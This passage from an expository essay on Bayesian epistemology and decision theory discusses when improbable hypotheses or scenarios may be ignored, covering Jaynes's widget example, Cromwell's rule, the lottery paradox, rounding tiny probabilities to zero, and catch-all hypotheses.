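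They conclude that we can ignore improbable theories if and only if at least one retained theory makes the evidence reasonably probable, or every omitted theory makes it reasonably improbable. This is a useful first check, but it uses only likelihoods, and priors matter too. Suppose the only retained theory that predicts the evidence has a prior of 10⁻⁶, and a thousand omitted theories with priors of 10⁻⁸ each predict it just as well. Then the omitted theories' contribution to the probability of the evidence, r, is about ten times the retained theories' contribution, K, even though a retained theory makes the evidence highly probable. Conversely, if K is one in a thousand and the omitted theories have a combined prior of one in a billion, omitting them is safe whatever the likelihoods are.

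### How a harmless omission becomes harmful

In the urn example, the omission causes an error after a single draw. More often, an omission is harmless at first and becomes harmful as evidence accumulates. The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through such a case in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, a draft chapter of his textbook on probability. A box contains a very large number of widgets, of which either one in three or one in six is bad, with priors of 1/11 and 10/11 respectively. A tester takes out fifty, and all of them are bad. If those are the only two hypotheses, the tester should now believe that one widget in three is bad, with a doubt of about one in 10¹⁴, but nobody who had seen fifty bad widgets in a row would believe this.

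Jaynes adds a third hypothesis, that the machine has broken and 99% of its widgets are bad, and gives it a prior probability of one in a million. The next table compares the results with and without this hypothesis.

| Bad widgets in a row | "One in three is bad", truncated | "One in three is bad", true | "The machine is broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000005 |
| 5 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.002 |
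| 10 | 0.990 | 0.626 | 0.368 |
| 11 | 0.995 | 0.364 | 0.635 |
| 15 | 0.9997 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

For the first five widgets, the tester loses almost nothing by leaving out the hypothesis that the machine is broken. By the eleventh, it is the most probable hypothesis. Each bad widget multiplies its odds against "one in three" by 0.99 / (1/3), or about 3, so a short run of bad widgets outweighs even a prior of one in a million. Jaynes compares the extra hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which we keep in reserve until we need it.

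More evidence can make it safer to leave out an improbable hypothesis. One good widget counts more against the hypothesis that the machine is broken than two bad ones count for it. If the proportion of bad widgets stays below about 79%, that hypothesis becomes less and less credible as testing continues.

### Leaving a scenario out of a decision

Fitelson and Thomason mention that ignoring implausible alternatives causes similar problems in decision theory, and refer to work by Mark Lance. A decision needs a different test, because it depends on which option is best and not on the exact probabilities. Suppose one option leads another by G in expected utility when we add up the retained scenarios, using their probabilities as they stand. If we include an omitted scenario of probability p, in which the first option does better by d, the lead becomes

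G + p × d.

If the first option does worse in that scenario, d is negative, and the first option still comes out ahead as long as p times the size of d is less than G. With more than two options, we can safely drop a scenario if its probability, multiplied by the most it could change the comparison between any two options, is less than the gap between the best two. If we drop several scenarios, we have to add up their effects.

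Suppose the factory has found five bad widgets in a row and the manager must either ship the batch or rework it. Shipping is worth $4,000 more than reworking if one widget in six is bad, and $1,000 less if one in three is bad. The credences in these two hypotheses are about 0.238 and 0.760, so the expected value of shipping is about $190 higher. There is also a credence of about 0.0019 that the machine is broken. If shipping would then be $50,000 worse than reworking, including this hypothesis reduces the advantage of shipping by $97, and the manager should still ship. If shipping would be $200,000 worse, the reduction is about $387, and the manager should rework. The hypothesis is equally probable in both cases, but the manager can ignore it only if shipping a broken batch would be less than about $98,000 worse than reworking it.

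Leaving out a hypothesis can also make a probability badly wrong without changing the decision. After ten bad widgets, the credence in "one in three" is 0.99 if the possibility of a broken machine is left out and 0.63 if it is included. The manager should rework the batch either way, because a broken machine is one more reason to do so. Only scenarios that favour another option can change a decision, so a scenario in which every option does equally well can be dropped however probable it is.

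Applying the test to every omitted scenario separately would take longer than including them all. *Humility and Complexity* (Greco 2025) quotes a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to rescue its battery from a room with a time bomb. Its designers have taught it to ignore irrelevant consequences, so it sits outside the room, adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

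A manager avoids the robot's mistake by setting limits for a whole class of scenarios at once. If the omitted scenarios have a total probability of at most 0.001, and none of them could change the comparison by more than $10,000, then together they can change it by at most $10. This works only if the stakes are limited. The next section covers extreme stakes, which can make even a minute probability decisive.

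### Cromwell's rule

Conditionalization can never raise a credence of zero, and the statistician Dennis Lindley thought this unreasonably rigid. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (Lindley 1980), he suggested adding a rule to the axioms that if a quantity has finitely many possible values, none of them should have probability zero. He named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who had advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Lindley exempted logic, because an accurate calculation can settle a question such as the millionth digit of pi.

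Philosophers usually call this rule regularity. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) defines a person's credences as regular if every claim that is true in some world has a credence above zero. The definition does not specify which worlds count. If we count the worlds a person has not yet ruled out, regularity fills a gap in Personal Probabilism by forbidding anyone to be certain that the billionth digit of pi is 7 until they have ruled out the other nine digits.

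The main argument for regularity is that people must be able to learn. David Lewis argued in 1980 that someone who started with irregular credences would refuse to believe some claims, no matter how strong the evidence for them. But Pruss (2021) observes that a hypothesis needs much more than a non-zero probability to be confirmable. If the prior for the broken machine were 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of one in a million, it would take 210 bad widgets in a row to make it the most probable hypothesis. A tester who planned to check only fifty widgets would notice no difference between that prior and zero.

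Regularity also faces a problem when there are infinitely many outcomes, as in de Finetti's lottery over the natural numbers. Lewis proposed giving each outcome an infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. Easwaran argues in *Regularity and hyperreal credences* that this popular proposal results from two mistakes.

Timothy Williamson's objection uses an endless series of fair coin tosses. The probability that every toss lands heads is half the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. But these events differ only in when the series starts, so they should be equally probable. That is possible only if both probabilities are zero. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* extends the problem to outcomes in space, where merely moving a set of possible outcomes can change its probability. These are serious objections to regularity as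 a universal law, but they don't affect a calculation with finitely many hypotheses, such as the one about the widgets.

### Omitting a hypothesis and giving it probability zero

Greco argues that leaving a hypothesis out violates Cromwell's rule, even if it seems merely to ignore the hypothesis. His example is a poker player whose model covers only the standard 52 cards and so leaves out the possibility that an opponent holds a countess of clovers. The axioms give the whole set of worlds a probability of 1, so "none of the above" has probability zero. The model therefore gives non-standard cards probability zero as a class, if not individually.

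He is right about the model, and his conclusion agrees with the formula for truncation. With r left out, the posteriors of the retained hypotheses always add up to 1. But the player need not be certain that one of those hypotheses is true. A truncated posterior is the credence in T given the evidence and the supposition that one of the retained hypotheses is true. Someone can calculate with that supposition without believing it, just as an engineer can work out how a bridge would behave in still air. If the opponent then lays down a countess of clovers, a player who had only left that card out can build a new model, whereas a player who had given it a credence of zero, and who always conditionalized, could never come to believe what they saw.

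Greco also argues that small models cannot satisfy regularity in spirit, even if they include a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is true. A poker player's decision table might show that calling a bet with the better hand wins the pot, which treats the win as certain even though a furious opponent might shoot the winner. A model that listed every such possibility would be too large to use. Greco concludes that people are open-minded because they are willing to change models, not because of the probabilities within one. He admits that nobody has a good account of how people choose a model or when they should replace it.

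Lindley reached a similar position from statistics. Someone certain that a sequence of zeros and ones is random, with equal chances, will still give the next digit a 1/2 chance of being 1 after a hundred zeros. Allowing for an unknown bias fixes this, but the prediction stays near 1/2 for a sequence that strictly alternates. Letting each digit depend on the one before handles alternation but not a repeating pattern of three, and so on. Each model rules out something that the next one allows. Lindley therefore accepted that people would work with a simplified model that breaks his rule, as long as the model was very probable and they were ready to abandon it when unexpected data made it less so.

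Before such data arrive, the simplification costs little. If the omitted alternatives have a total probability of ε, leaving them out changes the credence in any claim by at most ε. (Lindley gives the looser limit of 2ε.)

### Surprise as a signal

Anyone who follows Lindley's advice needs to notice when the data have become unexpected. Unexpected data make K very small, where K is the number we divide by to make the truncated posteriors add up to 1. In the urn, K is 0.5 after an "A" ball and 10⁻¹⁵ after a "Z" ball. The posteriors add up to 1 whatever the data, so people who report only the final posteriors leave this information out.

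A small K is not enough by itself, however. Any particular sequence of a hundred fair coin tosses has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and most such sequences give no reason to doubt the coin. Lindley compares two sequences that are equally improbable on the simple model. One alternates between 0 and 1. The other has a 1 in every prime-numbered place and a 0 in every composite one. He says the first should make a scientist look for another model, because a reasonably probable one would explain it. No such model is available for the second, so the scientist can only conclude that something unusual has happened.

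The principle is correct, because the size of r matters only relative to K. But Lindley's verdict on the primes depends on the length of the sequence, which he does not give. Suppose the prior probability that someone arranged the results to match the primes is one in a million. With ten tosses, K is about one in a thousand, and coincidence remains much the better explanation. With a hundred tosses, arrangement would be overwhelmingly probable, even if its prior were 10⁻²⁰.

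This does not mean we can always find a hypothesis to displace the simple model. For any sequence of a hundred tosses, we could suggest afterwards that fate had decreed that sequence. This hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, but fate could have decreed any of 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. If they were all equally likely, the prior for this one is the prior for fate divided by 2¹⁰⁰. K is also 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the ratio of r to K is the prior odds of fate against a fair coin, and the tosses have given fate no support.

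The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that criticising a model requires methods from outside the Bayesian theory, such as calculating the probability, under the model alone, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Lindley replied that a formal investigation has to compare the model with alternatives, but he accepted that the first suspicion usually comes from something informal, such as a plot of the errors. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a statistician can use a check like Box's to decide when to look for an omitted hypothesis, then compare r with K to decide whether to restore the one they find.

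Restoring a hypothesis means giving it the prior it would have had at the start and then applying all the evidence again. If the tester thinks of a broken machine after fifty bad widgets, they should start from the prior of one in a million and count all fifty, which makes a broken machine almost certain. If they instead inserted the hypothesis at one in a million after the fiftieth widget, the first fifty would not count towards it, and it would need another thirteen bad widgets to overtake "one in three". The tester therefore has to keep the original data as well as the latest posteriors.

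## When a possibility may be treated as ruled out

The widget tester in the last section could assign a probability to the hypothesis that the machine was broken, but people set most possibilities aside without doing so. A manager who ships a batch of widgets plans as if no landslide will bury the lorry, without estimating the chance that one will. Savage needed to know when ignoring a possibility is legitimate before he could apply his theory to any real decision.

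### Savage's small worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage contrasted two proverbs. "Look before you leap" describes a person who considers every possible state of the world and chooses one plan for the rest of their life. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" describes someone who deals with one problem at a time. Savage took the first as the ideal, but admitted that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way, so people have to work with what he called a small world.

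In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can add it to the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The decision table has only two states, "good" and "rotten", each of which covers many more specific states, such as ones in which the pan catches fire or the guests never arrive. The consequences are also coarse, since the value of a six-egg omelette depends on whether anyone is hungry. Unlike a truncated calculation, which drops hypotheses, a small world averages over the details it does not mention.

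Giving a consequence a single average value can make a model misstate someone's credences. Suppose someone can win an umbrella by betting on tomorrow's weather, and has credence 0.5 that it will be cloudy. An umbrella is worth 9 units to them on a cloudy day and 1 on a clear day, so a bet on cloud is worth 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 and a bet on clear weather is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. In a small world where the only consequences are "umbrella" and "no umbrella", the person's choices fit a credence of 0.9 in cloud and a fixed value of 5 for an umbrella. No choice between such bets would reveal the error.

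Savage called a small world like this a pseudo-microcosm. In a real microcosm, the probabilities agree with those of the larger world. He thought the difference would rarely mislead anyone, but he could not find a usable test for it. The obvious test is to compare the small world with the large one, but anyone who could do that would not need the small one. Savage regarded the choice of a small world as a matter of judgement and experience.

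### The lottery paradox

Low probability alone does not justify ruling out a possibility, as Henry Kyburg showed in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, and we accept any claim with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so we accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Putting these claims together, we conclude that no ticket will win, although we know that one will.

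Kyburg avoided the contradiction by not combining accepted claims. But people rule things out largely so that they can reason from several assumptions at once. For example, a manager who accepts that the machine works and that the lorry is sound wants to make plans that rely on both.

A bet at extreme odds is another test. Someone who has ruled out a win for ticket 1 should accept a bet that pays them a cent if the ticket loses and costs them $1 million if it wins. If the ticket has a 0.001 probability of winning, the bet loses them nearly $1,000 on average.

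Isaac Levi's answer in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) is that a claim is ruled out for a person if it is inconsistent with what they fully believe. He calls claims that are consistent with all their full beliefs serious possibilities. The person gives their full beliefs credence 1 and uses them without reservation, but may later find reasons to give them up. *Gambling with Truth* (1967) has a rule for adding to these beliefs. If a question has n possible answers, the person rejects an answer when its probability is below q/n, where q is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bold they are.

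If the question is which ticket will win, each answer has a probability of 1/1,000. This is never below q/1,000, so the person rejects nothing and the paradox does not arise. If the question is only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two answers, and "yes" has a probability of 0.001. Anyone with q above 0.002 rejects "yes", so they fully believe that the ticket will lose and should take the million-dollar bet.

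Hannes Leitgeb's *The Stability Theory of Belief* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about the lottery by different reasoning. In the theory's simplest form, the strongest claim a person believes must remain more than 50% probable whatever they learn that is compatible with it. When there are finitely many worlds, a person may rule out some that have positive probability only if each world they keep is more probable than all the ruled-out worlds together. Ruling out a win for ticket 1 removes a world of probability 0.001, but each remaining world is equally probable, so the condition fails. If the model has only two worlds, "ticket 1 wins" and "ticket 1 loses", the condition holds because the second has probability 0.999. In Leitgeb's theory, a person who believes that ticket 1 will lose still has a credence of 0.999 in that claim, and can use this credence to refuse the bet.

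Both theories let people combine their beliefs about a single question, but they make those beliefs depend on how the question divides the possibilities. They also leave out what is at stake in a decision. After five bad widgets, Leitgeb's condition lets the manager rule out the hypothesis that the machine is broken, because her credence in it, 0.0019, is below the 0.238 she gives to the less probable of the other two hypotheses. But whether she can safely ignore it depends on how much worse it would be to ship a broken batch, so no rule based only on probabilities can settle this.

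### Lewis's rules for ignoring

David Lewis's theory of knowledge allows for stakes. According to *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), a person knows a claim if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. Lewis gave rules for which possibilities we may properly ignore.

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Actuality | Nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case |
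| Belief | Nobody may ignore what they give, or ought to give, enough credence, and less is enough when an error would be disastrous |
| Resemblance | If one possibility may not be ignored, neither may others that saliently resemble it |
| Reliability | We may normally ignore failures of perception, memory and testimony |
| Method | We may normally assume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation is true |
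| Conservatism | We may normally ignore what people around us ignore |
| Attention | A possibility we are attending to is not one we are ignoring |

These rules handle both tests well. One ticket will actually win, so nobody may ignore that possibility. A win for any other ticket closely resembles it, so nobody may ignore those possibilities either, and nobody knows that their own ticket will lose. The million-dollar bet raises the stakes and draws attention to the possibility of losing, so a person has two reasons not to ignore it.

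The rules are less useful as advice, however. Under the rule of Actuality, the manager properly ignores the possibility that the machine is broken only if it is working, which is what she wants to know. This need not be a problem for Lewis, who was explaining when it is true to say that someone knows something. His rule of Attention is also too strict for decisions. Zoe was attending to the possibility of an escaped leopard when she left it off her list, so she may not know that there is no leopard in the yard, but she can still sensibly feed the hens.

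### Certainty relative to a context

Roger Clarke's *Belief Is Credence One (in Context)* (2013) and Daniel Greco's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* (2015) apply a similar idea to credences. On this view, to believe a claim is to have credence 1 in it relative to the possibilities open in the present context. Someone planning next month's budget ignores the possibility of a lottery win and is certain, for that purpose, of staying poor. When they think about the draw, all 1,000 outcomes are open, and their credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999. They never believe a contradiction, because their credences are coherent within each context. They also refuse the million-dollar bet, because the offer makes a win for ticket 1 an open possibility again.

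Greco extended the view in his book *Idealization in Epistemology* (2023). Roussos (2024) explains in *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology* that Greco thinks a Bayesian should build each model so that whatever needs to be uncertain in the problem is uncertain. Difficulties arise only when someone also expects the model to cover every elaboration of the problem, such as a bet at extreme odds or new information about the evidence. For example, a tester may treat it as certain that the first widget was bad, but if a colleague then reports that the gauge was faulty, the tester should build a new model that includes the gauge.

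This is a fair description of good practice, but it does not explain how to recognise an elaboration that matters. Shipping the widgets is a bet that the machine works, though nobody describes it to the manager that way. To see that she needs a larger model, she must already have at least a rough idea of how probable it is that the machine is broken and how much a broken machine would cost. So her credence of 1 that the machine works reflects a decision to set the other possibility aside, and cannot justify that decision.

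In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) lists several problems with excluding a state. A manager who excludes the possibility that a machine is broken becomes indifferent to how probable that is and how bad it would be. She would also refuse to pay a cent for a ticket that pays $1 million if the machine is broken, although at a credence of 0.0019 the ticket is worth $1,900. A contextualist can answer that the offer would change her context, but this answer again depends on someone making the offer.

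Contexts can also change in ways a person foresees. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) uses two lottery tickets to show how this can harm people who ignore possibilities they know to be false when making decisions. Ticket A wins a great prize if you guess all seven numbers, and ticket B wins a modest one if you guess at least five. Suppose you know that A will not win but do not know this about B. You hold B, and if you guess at least five numbers, someone will offer you A in exchange. You would accept, because you could no longer rule out a win for A. At present, however, you regard the swap as giving up a possible prize for nothing, so you pay a small fee to prevent the offer, even though you could keep B for free by refusing the swap.

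Reviewers of Greco's book have questioned how far he takes the idea. Greco applies it to Lewis's old beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway. He holds that Lewis had a single consistent state of belief, but that which state it was depends on the modeller's purposes. Roussos finds this permissiveness hard to square with Greco's strict view that probabilities can fill every role of ordinary belief. He adds that people who want to study failures of logic will not be satisfied by the reply that every model simplifies.

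In *Idealization in epistemology*, Thorstad objects that Greco offers little argument for his claim that limited agents can manage with small-world Bayesian models. Psychologists have found that people monitor their own memory differently from other people's. A natural explanation is that feelings of confidence or error guide them in their own case. A Bayesian process that worked the same way in both cases would not predict the difference. Thorstad also asks how we can judge whether someone's attitudes are coherent if there is no fact about which attitudes they hold. This objection matters more here. If the manager ships a broken batch, her employer will want to know whether she overlooked the risk or considered it and dismissed it, and the answer should not depend on which model the employer chooses.

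### Rounding tiny probabilities down to zero

If the stakes are unlimited, the last section's test for leaving a scenario out of a decision may never let us leave one out. In Pascal's Mugging, a story by Nick Bostrom based on earlier discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, a stranger promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return for ten livres. If Pascal's credence in the promise is one in a trillion, his expected gain is a million happy days, and if his credence is lower, the stranger can promise more days to make up for it.

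The St Petersburg game raises a similar problem. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player $2ⁿ, where n is the number of tosses. The probability of needing n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible value of n adds (1/2ⁿ) × $2ⁿ = $1 to the expected payment. There are infinitely many possible values, so the expected payment is infinite. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the original version, suggested in 1714 that people should count very small probabilities as zero.

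Kosonen identifies two modern defenders of this rule. Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that rationality permits people to ignore very small probabilities, and Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that it requires them to. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* defends the rule on the grounds that people who maximise expected utility in cases like these will probably end up poor and close to death. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* adds that the rule still lets people balance probability against value in a simple way among the outcomes that remain.

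The rule needs a threshold. The last column of the table shows roughly what the St Petersburg game is worth if we ignore every outcome whose probability is below the proposed threshold.

| Proposer | Threshold | Basis | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | $13 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 die within a day | $17 |
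| Monton | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | The chance of fifty tails in a row | $50 |

Monton accepts that the threshold varies from person to person. But if utility has no upper limit, then wherever the threshold lies, a chance just above it of winning a large enough prize will still outweigh any given sure gain. Such a gamble seems hardly more sensible than one just below the threshold.

### One fire or twenty

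A worse problem is that the rule's result depends on how finely we divide events. Suppose a factory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that would cost $10 million, and full insurance costs $5,000. The fire's probability is above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so we don't treat it as zero. The expected loss is $10,000, and the owner should insure. But if we list fires by the room in which they start, and there are twenty equally risky rooms, each fire has a probability of 1 in 20,000. Under the rule, we then treat every one of them as having zero probability, and the owner should refuse the insurance, although nothing about the factory has changed.

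Kosonen considers treating outcomes as the same if they have the same utility, which would make the twenty fires count as one outcome again. But if the damage differed by a dollar from room to room, they would still count as twenty.

Pruss (2022) gives a case in which the rule excludes every outcome. A machine picks a whole number at random from −1 to some large number N, and you receive that many dollars. If N is 20,000, you can lose at most a dollar and will gain about $10,000 on average. But each outcome has a probability of only 1 in 20,002, which is below Buffon's threshold, so a person who follows the rule has no outcomes left to evaluate.

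Small risks can also add up over a series of choices, and Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem of this kind in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016). Suppose you can earn a dollar each time you spin a wheel that has a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing you. Under Buffon's threshold, each spin counts as safe, so you should always spin again. Over 20,000 spins, you would have about a 63% chance of dying.

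Smith and Monton replied that people should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. This works if you know that you will face 20,000 spins, since the combined risk is far above the threshold. It is less helpful when different people make the choices. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many operators each control a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it. If there are 100,000 operators, each with an independent chance of 1 in 20,000, at least one will almost certainly succeed if they all try. But if each ignores their own chance, nobody tries. Operators who instead consider the group's chance will try when there are many systems and do nothing when there is only one, although each system's chance of stopping the asteroid is the same in both cases.

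### Can a better version of the rule escape?

Kosonen compares several ways to make the rule precise.

| Version | What it ignores | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | Outcomes below the threshold | Can favour an option that is never better and sometimes worse |
| Lexical discounting | The same outcomes, except to break ties | The same |
| State discounting | States of the world below the threshold | Circular preferences or a preference for a worse option, depending on the details |
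| Tail discounting | The very best and very worst outcomes, except to break ties | People can pay for what they could have kept for free |

Naive and lexical discounting can both rank a better option below a worse one. Let the threshold again be 1 in 10,000. One ticket pays $10 with a probability of 1.5 in 10,000. A second pays out in the same circumstances, but in half of those cases it pays $11 instead of $10. The second ticket is better, but each of its prizes has a probability of only 0.75 in 10,000, so both methods rank it below the first.

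Tail discounting avoids this problem by arranging the outcomes from worst to best and removing a fixed amount of probability from each end, so it does not matter how finely we divide the outcomes in between. In the factory example, it removes 1 in 10,000 from the chance of a fire and leaves 9 in 10,000. The expected loss falls from $10,000 to about $9,000, so the owner should insure, however many rooms there are. Tail discounting also gives a sensible answer in Pruss's game, where it drops about two numbers from each end.

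Someone who uses it can still be exploited with the two lottery tickets. Suppose B wins $1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and A wins $1 million with probability 1 in 100,000. A's prize lies wholly in the tail, so the person treats A as worthless except as a tie-breaker and values B at about 90 cents. But once five numbers match, A has a 1 in 100 chance of winning and is worth far more than $1,000. The person will therefore pay up to 90 cents now to prevent a swap of B for A that they would welcome later.

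Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the rule either recommends gambles as extreme as those the rule was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the difficulty does not depend on any particular rule. In their story, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then to exchange that for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%.

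| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three properties.

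A theory is reckless if, for any sure finite payoff and any positive probability, however small, a chance of some larger finite payoff at that probability is better than the sure one. It is timid if, however small a drop in probability must be to count as slight, there is some payoff and some slight drop that no finite increase in the payoff could make up for. It is non-transitive if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Every theory has at least one of these properties. If a theory is not timid, a large enough finite payoff can make up for each slight drop, so a chain of improvements leads from certainty to any positive probability. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect in the chain is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

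The simplest way for a theory to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose that ten billion happy years would come very close to the limit. One gamble gives you ten billion happy years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. A second gamble gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The timid theory can rank the first gamble higher, because the extra happy years add almost nothing to a value already near its limit.

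Timid theories also make choices depend on matters that nobody can affect. If value has an upper limit and distant galaxies once contained enough flourishing lives, then helping hundreds of millions of poor people today would hardly improve the world. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. Their objection relies on the principle that matters we can't affect should not change the ranking of our options. But Kosonen, citing Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), explains that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance, the rule that we should prefer one option to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. This conflict weakens the case against timidity, though the conclusion about poverty remains just as hard to accept.

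Limiting value doesn't even stop a theory from favouring long shots. Suppose historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was as good as the present. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if they are right, and another would benefit a few people if they are wrong. If they are right, the world is already close to the limit, so the first policy adds almost nothing. A timid theory may therefore prefer the second. Tail discounting, meanwhile, implies that creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

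Recklessness leads to different problems. Beckstead and Thomas show how to construct, for any reckless theory, a gamble like the St Petersburg game that the theory ranks above every one of the gamble's possible outcomes. Someone who played it would want to exchange their winnings, however large, for a ticket to play again. The only way to avoid this is to deny that an option is at least as good as another when its outcome is at least as good whatever happens. A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any guaranteed finite payoff, assuming only that infinite payoffs are better than finite ones and that some weak assumptions about ranking hold. Cromwell's rule makes this worse, because a person who follows it can't give the infinite payoff a credence of zero if they consider it possible.

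Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity, but doing so has a practical drawback. A person who prefers each of the devil's tickets to the one before, and the first ticket to the last, would accept all 50,000 trades and then pay to get the original ticket back.

People can't easily avoid the choice by being unsure which theory of value is right, either. A common proposal is that they should weight each theory by their credence in it and maximise expected utility across the theories. Beckstead and Thomas argue that, on this approach, anyone with any credence in a reckless theory must be reckless too.

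## Possibilities that nobody has listed

The last two sections dealt with possibilities that someone has considered and wants to ignore. An unaware person has never conceived of the possibility, and so has no credence in it. Zoe, for example, had no credence in there being a fox because the possibility had not occurred to her. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* notes that Savage's theory does not allow for this.

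De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, gives the example of someone with a wrapped book who wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. Someone who merely thought short stories unlikely would pay a small price for a bet on them, but this person has no price for that bet, and describing it to them would make them aware of the possibility. Someone betting on a digit of pi is in a different position, since they have listed all ten digits and lack only the calculation.

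### The catch-all

People who suspect that their list is incomplete can add a catch-all, a name that Abner Shimony introduced in 1970. If C is the catch-all and T₁, T₂ and so on are the listed theories, the probability of the evidence E is

P(E) = P(T₁) × P(E | T₁) + P(T₂) × P(E | T₂) + … + P(C) × P(E | C).

The last term needs a likelihood for the catch-all, P(E | C). This is the average of the unlisted theories' likelihoods, weighted by how probable each theory would be if C were true. An astronomer in 1900 could work out what Newton's theory implied about Mercury's orbit, but not what general relativity implied, because nobody had formulated it.

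Suppose theory A has a prior of 0.5 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.1, theory B has a prior of 0.3 and gives it 0.02, and the catch-all has a prior of 0.2. The posteriors depend heavily on the catch-all's likelihood, which is missing.

| Likelihood of the catch-all | Theory A | Theory B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 |

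The odds of A against B are about 8 to 1 in every row. Wesley Salmon therefore recommended in 1990 that scientists compare the listed theories with one another rather than try to calculate a probability for the catch-all. Shimony similarly confined probabilities to the hypotheses of a particular investigation. With these restrictions, scientists can say that A is much better than B, but not whether A is probably true.

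Scientists cannot always safely ignore the catch-all. Fitelson and Thomason suspect that often in the history of science, no known theory made the evidence fairly probable, and scientists could not rule out that an unknown theory did.

John Earman pointed out in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) that conversations, idle speculation and even dreams constantly suggest new possibilities. One way to accommodate a new theory is to give it part of the catch-all's probability. But if the catch-all has a probability of only 0.2, no new theory can start with more than 0.2, however good it looks.

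De Canson thinks philosophers have exaggerated the difficulty. If the person who gave the book loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to expect something other than a novel or poems, even without knowing what. Familiar hypotheses can also be hard to assess, for instance if the recipient has no idea whether the giver prefers novels to poems. She is right that people can have good grounds for a credence in the catch-all, but her examples mostly concern the catch-all's overall probability. They give a physicist no way to judge how probable an unformulated theory would make tomorrow's measurement.

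### What the record of science suggests

The history of science may at least help set the catch-all's prior. De Canson quotes Henri Poincaré, who described the ruins of abandoned theories piled on one another. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of alternatives that the evidence of their day supported well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, thought that parts of the body sent particles to the reproductive organs, which passed them on to the offspring. According to Stanford, he never grasped the alternative that parents and children resemble each other because both develop from the same hereditary material. Stanford concluded that today's fundamental theories probably have serious alternatives that nobody has conceived.

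His argument does not give a number, but we might calculate one as follows. Suppose that 8 of 10 comparable theories were eventually replaced by one that nobody had thought of. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a probability of 9/12 = 0.75 that the next theory will be replaced in the same way.

The main objection is that past theories are a poor sample. Michael Devitt argued that scientific methods have improved, so today's scientists are less likely to miss a good alternative. Ludwig Fahrbach added that science has grown so fast that most scientific work is recent, and that the best-supported theories have been stable during this period. If we counted only recent theories and found that 1 of 10 had been replaced, Laplace's rule would give a probability of 2/12, or about 0.17, that the next one will be replaced. Stanford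 replied in 2015 that peer review and competition for grants may have made scientists more conservative, and so worse at exploring radical alternatives.

The record is a good reason not to give the catch-all a negligible prior in fundamental science, but it does not support a precise figure, because scientific theories are not independent draws from a fixed population. Estimates of the chance of something new work better when the observations come from a stable source. If a biologist catches 100 butterflies and 12 of them belong to species caught only once, a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives a probability of about 0.12 that the next butterfly will be of a new species.

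### Making room for a new possibility

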